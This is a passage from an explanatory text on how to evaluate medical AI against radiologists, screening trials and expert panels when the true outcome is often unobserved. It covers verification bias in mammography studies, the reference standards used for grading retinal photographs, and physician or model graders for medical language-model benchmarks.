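| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses pneumonia | 80 | 120 |
| Misses pneumonia (false negatives) | 20 | 30 |
| Correctly diagnoses it | N − 20 | N − 30 |
| Diagnoses it wrongly (false positives) | 100 − N | 150 − N |

We don't know N, but it cancels out when we compare A and B, as it did in Dane County. B has ten more false negatives and 50 more false positives than A. If B were as skilled as A and just more willing to diagnose, B would have missed fewer cases. So B must be less skilled.

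Chan and his co-authors found this pattern among practicing radiologists. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where two of the researchers work, reports that differences in skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. In the researchers' model, less skilled radiologists know they are often unsure and diagnose more patients to avoid missing cases, so telling them to diagnose fewer would make them miss even more.

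To compare a radiologist's skill with a machine's, we need both to diagnose at the same rate, just as we needed equal release rates to compare judges with a risk score. Suppose a machine would diagnose 150 of these patients and miss only 12 cases. It misses fewer than A, but it also makes 62 more false positives, and A might do just as well by diagnosing more patients. We could raise the machine's threshold until it also diagnoses 80 patients and then count its misses, but we couldn't count them all reliably from old records. If the machine clears a patient whom the radiologist diagnosed and treated, we can't tell from the patient's recovery whether she had pneumonia.

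The finding is also a reason for caution about the bail studies that extrapolate from strict judges to lenient ones. The extrapolation is correct only if lenient judges are not systematically better or worse than strict ones at judging risk. The same method applied to these radiologists would imply that diagnosing more people causes more missed cases.

### Using what is known about the whole population

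Sometimes researchers know how common a disease is even though they don't know who has it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use this knowledge to limit what could be true of untested patients. The overall rate of a disease is an average of the rates among tested and untested people:

P(disease) = P(tested) × P(disease | tested) + P(untested) × P(disease | untested)

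The data cover 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, in the following ten years. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of the women who had a mammogram. So out of every 1,000 women, 510 were tested and about 15 of those were diagnosed with cancer. Test results alone can't show how many of the other 490 had cancer. But national statistics suggest that about 2% of all the women, or 20 in 1,000, would develop it. That leaves about five cancers among the 490 untested women, a rate of about 1%.

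The answer depends heavily on the figure for the whole population. If it were 2.5% instead of 2%, about ten of the untested women would have cancer, and their rate would double. People who volunteer for a research database may also differ from the rest of the country.

We can't tell from a known total which untested women are at risk. To work that out, Balachandar and colleagues assume that some facts about a woman affect whether she is tested only through her risk of cancer. In their example, a patient's height might make no difference to testing once her risk is taken into account. Their model also allows for private information that affects both the risk and the decision to test.

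Without the known total, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. In Britain, women under 50 seldom have mammograms unless something suggests a higher risk, so the youngest tested women are unusual. Adding the total corrected the age pattern. The researchers could also check some predictions for untested women who came to a follow-up visit after the ten years. By then, doctors had found cancer in 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk and 1.6% of those in the lowest. However, women who return for a visit may not be typical of those who don't.

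## Breast screening: waiting for the cancers that were missed

In the emergency-room study, researchers searched later records for harm to patients whom doctors hadn't tested. Breast screening allows a more systematic check, because programmes invite the same women back every one to three years and cancer registries record many of the cancers that appear in between.

Most women who attend screening have no symptoms. A radiographer X-rays both breasts, and in most European programmes two radiologists read the resulting mammogram. If they suspect cancer, sometimes after discussing the case at a consensus meeting, they recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Radiologists in southern Sweden recall about 2% of women, and about a quarter of those turn out to have cancer. The other 98% don't have a biopsy, so nobody knows at that point how many cancers the radiologists missed.

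### Cancers between rounds

Some missed cancers are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. But many interval cancers were not missed at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31.1%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82, even though they knew that cancer had followed. Some of those 82 cancers had probably not yet begun to grow.

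Counting interval cancers also leaves out some mistakes. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook may cause no symptoms before the next screening. If radiologists find it then, it counts as a success for them.

### Old mammograms favour the radiologists

The cheapest way to compare AI with radiologists is to run it on old mammograms and look up who had cancer. But the radiologists' decisions determined who got a biopsy. This causes verification bias, the error that arises when only cases flagged by the existing decision-maker receive the definitive test.

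Suppose radiologists read the mammograms of 10,000 women and recall 200, of whom 50 have cancer. An AI later run on the same images also flags 200 women, 180 of whom the radiologists recalled, including 48 of the 50 with cancer. The radiologists cleared the other 20. None of those 20 had a biopsy, so a researcher who relies on biopsies will count them all as false alarms.

Within two years, four of the 20 develop cancer. So do 16 women whom neither the radiologists nor the AI had flagged.

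| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, from biopsies alone | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| False alarms, from biopsies alone | 150 | 152 |
| Cancers found, after two years | 50 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| False alarms, after two years | 150 | 148 |

The radiologists appear to miss no cancers when biopsies are the only evidence, because the only known cancers are then the ones they found. After two years of follow-up, the AI is slightly ahead on both measures.

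Even this result is provisional, because some of the 16 remaining "false alarms" among the 20 women may be cancers that nobody has noticed yet. But the AI may also have flagged a harmless shadow in one breast of a woman who later developed cancer in the other. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) therefore had radiologists check whether the AI had marked the right place on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers.

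A Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, partly corrects for verification bias by also counting cancers found in the next screening round and later. Many studies follow women less thoroughly. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that only seven of 13 studies checked a cancer registry for women with negative results, although it
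 elsewhere reports that 11 of the 13 included interval cancers.

A more direct remedy is to follow up on what the AI flags while the women can still be examined. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening in Aberdeen found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and that doctors diagnosed another 11 with the support of AI.

### Google's study of 2020

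The best-known comparison on old mammograms is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, which McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020. They tried to reduce verification bias with a long follow-up. British women are screened every three years, so the researchers counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months, which allowed three extra months for delays. They counted her as free of cancer only if a mammogram at least 21 months later showed nothing suspicious. For American women, who are screened every one or two years, the limit for a cancer diagnosis was 27 months.

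The researchers explain that radiologists are "gatekeepers for biopsy", so a short follow-up favours them. Including the next round weakens this advantage but doesn't remove it, because radiologists read those mammograms too. If they miss the same cancer twice, the AI's correct detection still counts as a false alarm. The rule also excluded 19% of the British test cases for lack of follow-up, and women who stop attending may differ from those who continue.

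In the British test, which covered 25,856 women, the AI gave fewer false alarms than the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It also missed fewer cancers, but that difference could have been due to chance. It did not outperform the radiologists' joint verdict, which is what British women receive. The AI's advantage was clearer in the American test, which came from a single hospital where one radiologist had read each mammogram. The share of cancers it found was 9.4 percentage points higher than the radiologists' share, and the share of women without cancer it wrongly flagged was 5.7 points lower. The AI had only each woman's latest mammogram and her age, while the radiologists could also consult her earlier mammograms and medical history.

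Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) soon criticised the study in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They wanted researchers to publish their code, models and computing set-up so that others could reproduce their results, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, from UHN, the Canadian hospital network where Haibe-Kains works. The criticism implies that outsiders had to take Google's figures largely on trust, but it doesn't show that the figures were wrong.

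### The Swedish trial

A study of old mammograms also can't show what radiologists would do with an AI's advice. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned each of 105,934 women to one of two groups after her mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

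In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores below 10, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing the suspicious areas, after reading the images without them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

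*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 women).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
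| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. As in Dane County, random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so the interval cancers that no radiologist could have spotted shouldn't bias the comparison.

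The trial compares human-with-AI and human-alone. It doesn't test AI-alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and made the decision. Radiologists often disagreed with the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed at extra-high risk. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of its scores. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), an interim safety analysis of the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had expected the scores to help by making radiologists more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of the others.

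In that interim analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 7 or less, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. The trial didn't test letting the AI clear such women alone, and the count of six leaves out any cancers the radiologists missed.

### How much worse is acceptable?

MASAI's main aim was to test whether radiologists could do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers. Its non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration that would still count as acceptable, was 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. At the control group's rate, that would be one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened.

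The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test, but it would have failed if the margin had been 15% instead of 20%.

"Non-inferior" is therefore a weaker claim than "equally good", and much weaker than "better". The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

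Choosing the margin is a value judgment, much like choosing the loss ratio in the bail studies. Lång and colleagues say they weighed interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. A programme that can't hire enough radiologists might accept a wider margin, while a woman who would rather have two people read her mammogram might want a narrower one.

### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

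A larger German study, PRAIM, was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could decide case by case whether to use viewing software with AI. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used that software.

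The AI tagged more than half of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a warning if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their list of waiting cases before they chose which software to use. Some read the tagged cases with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. Easy cases therefore tended to end up in the AI group, and cases more likely to be cancer in the control group.

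The researchers learned about this while still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have been read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
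| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting raises the AI group's advantage in detection from about 8% to 17.6%, and it turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The correction is sensible, but the conclusions depend heavily on it. It wouldn't remove all the bias if, for example, a radiologist switched software after glancing at an image and seeing that it was difficult. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, where the true effect should be zero, and got a difference of 0.8%. They take this to mean that no bias remains, but the margin of error runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

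They also report that 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted one of the AI's warnings, and say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim seems too strong, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the warning in another 1,156 cases, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. So verification bias can persist even when the AI is in use.

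### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Both studies found more cancers with AI, but some cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without noticing them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and treating it doesn't benefit her. Nobody can tell which women are overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the cancer before anyone can see what it would have done. A biopsy correctly shows that a woman has cancer, but not whether it would have harmed her.

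Overdiagnosis is also a problem for comparisons on old mammograms. If radiologists found a harmless cancer that the AI would not have flagged, the comparison counts this as a miss by the AI.

Researchers look for indirect signs of overdiagnosis, mainly extra in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, and especially low-grade ones. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ, but the number of low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts didn't rise, which Hernström and colleagues find reassuring. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. In PRAIM, in situ cancers in the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance.

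In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets MASAI's extra detections as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless invasive cancer would probably have these features too.

In MASAI, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, there were 420 cancers with AI and 355 without, although the two groups should have had about the same number to begin with. Some of the difference of 65 may be luck. The rest are probably cancers that women in the control group also have, but that nobody has found. We don't yet know whether those cancers will surface later, which would mean AI brought the diagnosis forward, or never surface, which would mean it caused overdiagnosis.

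The trial's other main result was sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). But finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless and we left them out, sensitivity with AI would be 76.9%, and more than half the improvement would disappear.

Earlier technologies also give reason for caution. Lång and colleagues note that an older kind of computer-aided detection led to 34% more in situ cancers being found, but no more invasive ones. They add that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but that researchers haven't convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

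### What longer follow-up could settle

Later screening rounds could show whether AI found cancers early or found harmless ones. If it mostly found cancers early, the total number found in the control group should gradually catch up. A lasting gap would suggest overdiagnosis. This comparison only works if the control group continues to be screened without AI, because otherwise AI would find the harmless cancers in that group too.

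A fall in advanced cancers would be better evidence of benefit, because overdiagnosis can't cause it. In MASAI, 82 screen-detected and interval cancers were larger than 20 millimetres with AI and 96 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any benefit from earlier detection may also take another screening round or two to appear.

The most convincing evidence would be fewer deaths from breast cancer among all the women assigned to AI. Survival after diagnosis would be a misleading substitute. If a woman will die at 70 regardless of treatment, finding her cancer at 63 instead of 66 lengthens her survival after diagnosis from four years to seven. But detecting a difference in deaths takes a very large trial and many years, and by then radiologists will probably be using a different AI.

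*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whom AI rated as high-risk after a clear mammogram. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure". The trial gave a further test to some of the women whom a study of old mammograms would count as false alarms. But to know how much of the benefit came from the AI's choice of women, we would also need to know how much MRI helps women whom the AI rates as low-risk.

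England launched a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will invite nearly 700,000 women. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), this will take three years. EDITH will have more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could measure a change in interval cancers much more precisely. But women in England wait three years between screenings, so a full count of those cancers is unlikely before about 2032.

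## Grading eye photographs: experts as the standard of truth

Researchers who study diabetic retinopathy usually compare AI with the opinions of doctors who have looked at the same photograph, whereas those who study breast screening can wait for missed cancers to appear. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment greatly reduces the risk if doctors find the disease in time, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes.

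Graders place each photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Researchers call moderate or worse disease "referable", meaning the patient should see a specialist. Whether disease is referable can depend on a single red dot. The disease may be mild if the dot is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, or moderate if it is a small bleed.

### A vote among eight doctors

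Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs that 54 eye doctors and senior trainees had graded. They then tested it on 9,963 new photographs from American screening sites, each graded by eight ophthalmologists, and 1,748 from French hospitals, each graded by seven. The graders couldn't see each other's answers. A photograph counted as referable if at least half of its graders said it was.

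The eight doctors agreed with each other 95.9% of the time, but mainly because most photographs showed little or no disease. On the photographs that the vote classed as referable, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight agreed on fewer than one in five.

At a strict threshold, the algorithm found 90.3% of the referable cases in the American test and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other photographs. At a looser one, it found 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. The researchers plotted the eight doctors on the same chart, though each doctor's votes had helped define the right answers.

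### Discussing the disagreements

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, replaced the vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then met and discussed every disagreement until they all accepted one grade, which became the reference answer for that photograph. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but took no part in the discussion.

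By the agreed grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

| | Moderate or worse disease found | Other photographs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74–82% | 99% |
| Retina specialists, by vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, by vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Algorithm | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The 2016 rules would have counted the specialists' vote as correct by definition. Compared with the grades the same specialists reached through discussion, the vote missed 25 of the 210 cases. Discussion changed 113 of the vote's grades, 97 of them to a more serious grade. The algorithm found more disease than any of the doctors but also gave more false alarms, partly because the researchers had set its threshold low.

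The choice of standard also affected how much the algorithm seemed to have improved since 2016. Given one photograph with moderate or worse disease and one without, the 2016 algorithm rated the first as riskier 95.2% of the time when the standard was the specialists' vote and 94.2% when it was their agreed grades. The new algorithm scored 98.6% by both standards. For detecting even mild disease, sharper images improved the score by less than one point under the vote, but from 95.2% to 98.4% under the agreed grades. The sharper images probably let the algorithm detect microaneurysms that most of the specialists had at first overlooked, so these detections counted as mistakes under the vote.

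A specialist who reviewed the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' vote and the agreed grades attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms. Another 20% were about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The discussions also showed that some specialists had been using the wrong distance rule for deposits near the centre of the retina, a mistake that would have looked like a medical disagreement in a vote.

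The specialists refined the definitions as they talked, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Some of the ophthalmologists' "errors" may therefore only reflect a different reading of a vague scale. The algorithm had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure.

### How a discussion can go wrong

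When three graders vote independently, they can't sway each other, but one who alone notices a real microaneurysm is outvoted two to one. In a discussion, she can point it out to the others. However, graders may also give way for reasons unrelated to the photograph. A junior doctor may defer to a senior one, or the last person to disagree may give in just to end the session, and the record will still show a unanimous answer.

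One of Krause's three specialists initially found 82% of the cases that the panel later agreed on, while the other two found about 75%. We can't tell from the grades alone whether that specialist was the best at spotting cases or the most persuasive.

Some studies instead let a senior doctor settle disagreements between two graders. This takes less time than a full discussion, but the standard for the hardest cases is then one person's opinion.

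Researchers can reduce these problems by collecting independent grades first, as Krause and colleagues did, and by holding the discussion anonymously in writing. A second panel can regrade a sample of the cases to show how much the answers depend on who is on the panel. Graders also should not see the AI's output, because it may sway them and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

### Sitting on the panel that marks you

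Even a well-run panel makes mistakes, and these affect the scores of everyone it judges. Suppose three graders answer yes or no, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A perfect AI therefore agrees with the majority only 97.2% of the time, and the other 2.8% count as its errors.

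A panel member disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way. This happens if she is right and both are wrong (0.9 × 0.1²) or if she is wrong and both are right (0.1 × 0.9²). These cases add up to 9%, so she scores 91%. An equally able outsider scores 87.8%, because he agrees with the majority only when he and the majority are both right or both wrong (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028).

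| | Truly right | Agrees with a majority of three | Agrees with a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Panel member | 90% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Equally able outsider | 90% | 87.8% | 89.8% |

An AI that scored 91% against the panel of three would appear to match its members, but would actually be right 93.4% of the time. Researchers can remove the members' advantage by comparing each doctor with a majority of the others. A larger panel also reduces it, from 3.2 percentage points with three graders to about 0.3 with seven.

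### When experts make the same mistakes

Larger panels help only if graders make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a faint sign of disease that doctors habitually overlook, and the panel is right about the rest. Measured against the panel's answers, a perfect AI will flag those 50 and score 95%, while an AI that has learned to overlook the sign will score 100%. Asking 70 doctors instead of seven would not change these scores, and discussion helps only if somebody notices the sign.

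An AI trained on doctors' labels is likely to pick up their habits, so when similar doctors set the standard for the test, it gets credit for copying their mistakes. In the 2016 study, the doctors on the test panels came from the group whose grades had trained the algorithm. Gulshan and colleagues picked those who had been most consistent when they graded the same photograph twice, but a doctor who always overlooks the same sign is also consistent. The researchers acknowledged that their algorithm might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, and they called for a test against a standard set by other experts.

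The best remedy is a test that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgment. Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is hard to see in a flat photograph, so both studies used fatty deposits as a proxy for it. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional scan of the retina, can reveal the swelling itself. Krause and colleagues recommend including OCT in future standards.

For other diseases, a biopsy may serve the same purpose, though a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were 75.3% concordant overall but only 48% for borderline cases.

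Researchers can also wait to see who becomes ill. In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, a model ranked Thai patients with mild or no retinopathy by their risk of getting worse. The researchers then checked whether those who had moderate or worse disease at the next screening had been ranked in the top half. This tests a prediction rather than a reading of the current photograph. As in breast screening, though, graders could miss the same sign at both screenings.

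### Screening outside the laboratory

Several programmes have tested AI on patients as they arrived. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a 2018 trial of 900 American primary care patients led to the first regulatory clearance of such a system. The system found 87.2% of cases with more than mild disease and ruled it out in 90.7% of the other patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Chinese evaluation of 47,000 patients, in which AI found 83.3% of cases of referable disease and ruled it out in 92.5% of the other patients.

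*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's system in Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same patients' images, and the two gave false alarms about equally often.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an AI system after it had screened more than 600,000 people. Three ophthalmologists graded each of 4,537 photographs sampled from routine use. The AI found 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases and cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It rated four of the serious cases as moderate, but the programme also refers moderate cases, so it would have referred every serious case in the sample. The sample had only 146 serious cases,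 however, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.

These percentages leave out many difficult photographs. The AI couldn't grade 20.9% of the images, including about a third of those from people over 60, while the doctors couldn't grade 13.1%. The programme also refers patients whose images can't be graded, which is safe but adds to the specialists' work. Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the cases the AI was most likely to get wrong. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, also name missing and poor images among the main difficulties of screening in practice.

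Field studies like the Indian one show how a system performs with real cameras and patients, but they still treat doctors' readings of photographs as the truth.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

When no better test exists, statisticians can try to estimate graders' error rates from how often they agree. A latent-class model assumes that each photograph belongs to one of two hidden classes, diseased or healthy. In the simplest version, two graders have the same accuracy p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 82% of photographs, then

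p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82

which gives p = 0.9, if we assume that they do better than chance. So we can estimate their accuracy without ever seeing a right answer.

Real graders differ from one another, and may be better at recognising healthy eyes than diseased ones. With three graders, a model that allows for this has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and two error rates for each grader. Three yes-or-no grades can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide exactly seven independent numbers. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven, leaving none to test whether the graders' errors are independent.

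If the errors aren't independent, the model can be badly wrong. Suppose two graders overlook disease in the same 10% of photographs and are right about the rest. They agree every time, so the simple model puts their accuracy at 100%. An AI that has learned to make the same mistakes will look like further evidence that they are right, and an AI that spots the overlooked disease will look inaccurate.

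### Learning from what experts agree on

The hotline researchers, De-Arteaga and colleagues, use agreement between experts differently, to fill in outcomes that selective labels hide. In 2018, they trained a model to predict which calls workers would pass on for investigation. If a call had less than a 5% predicted chance of being passed on, they proposed recording its unseen outcome as "no placement". This assumes that workers are usually right when they nearly all decide the same way. The method made little difference to measured accuracy on the county's real data, because the model identified only a few calls that workers would so reliably dismiss.

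*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to outcomes that are poor proxies. For example, a record of which children left home misses those who needed other help. The researchers therefore trained the AI on the workers' decisions where workers seemed consistent and on the recorded outcome elsewhere.

Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers can't measure agreement between workers directly. Instead, they look for calls where a model can predict the decision with at least 95% confidence. To guard against mistaking one worker's habit for a consensus, they then test whether the prediction would change if any one worker's past decisions counted slightly more.

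A test of the method used emergency patients' records and 20 simulated experts, so it was known which patients needed priority. An AI trained only on recorded outcomes ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't about 80% of the time. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised this to 86%. The method still did slightly better than training on recorded outcomes alone when half the experts turned away every woman, and when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. But when all 20 turned away every woman, the AI learned their prejudice as if it were knowledge, and the score fell to 60%.

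De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that records of decisions can't show whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest checking how much the method changes the selection rates of different groups. The gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points in the simulation where the method failed, and by 10 to 21 points in the simulations where it worked, so a shift is a warning sign but not proof of bias.

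### Physicians' checklists for language models

Experts also set the standard for AI systems that answer medical questions in ordinary language. Two good answers may share hardly a sentence, so a single reference answer isn't enough. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care. A language model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether each answer meets those criteria.

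To check the grading, OpenAI also had physicians make 60,896 such judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas report that when more than one physician judged the same answer by the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Usually only two physicians judged a case, so larger panels would have disagreed more often.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments and the criterion 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. So a few harsh graders aren't the main cause of the disagreement. The odds of physicians splitting were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. The researchers conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". That may be too strong, because each physician judged a case only once, so the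 unexplained part includes carelessness and changes of mind.

High agreement can also be misleading when most answers get the same verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers on average, depending on which model had written them. But they judged only about 15% of the weakest models' answers correct. Two doctors who each rejected 85% of answers at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

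kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 89% would then give a kappa of only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The physicians' actual kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

### A model as the grader

Language models now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a small open model, Gemma-4-31B, on OpenAI's physician judgments. The model scored 0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while physicians scored 0.672 when the researchers compared each one only with the others. The model's higher score doesn't show that it judges better, because an AI could also get such a score by learning the graders' common habits. In the panel example, a perfect AI agrees with each grader 90% of the time, while two graders agree with each other 82% of the time, but an AI that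 had learned only those habits could also reach 90%.

A model grader can also agree well with physicians and still be too strict. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, model graders agreed with a physician panel about as well as with each other, but the physicians' scores averaged about seven points higher. *MeditronFO* reports that changing the grader lowered one model's score on part of HealthBench by 6.4 points and appeared to raise it on others, so scores from different graders aren't comparable.

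More concrete criteria may reduce disagreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of items. Another option is to report the disagreement. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, separates cases on which physicians agree from ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous cases, it compares the model's answers with the spread of the physicians' opinions. Reporting disagreement makes even more sense where people disagree about values, as in content moderation.

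Models now score higher than doctors on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives results from HealthBench Professional, a harder test that OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI's system for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built both the test and the winning system, but it deliberately included many questions that its own models had found difficult, which should have lowered their scores. *InclusionMed* (2026), an outside comparison of 22 models, kept HealthBench Professional but dropped the original HealthBench because it didn't separate current models well.

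A checklist may also undervalue a doctor's short reply that would have been enough for the patient. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, which reduces the advantage of long answers but can't show which omissions would have mattered. In another comparison, from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew who had written each response, and the reviewers didn't see what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

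## Diagnosing simulated patients, and the step to real clinics

Graders can use a checklist to score an AI's answer to a medical question, but a doctor also has to decide what to find out. She asks about the patient's complaint, orders a test and uses the result to choose the next one. Old records are a poor way to test an AI on this. They contain results only for the tests the patient's doctors ordered, so if the AI orders a different scan, there is no result to give it.

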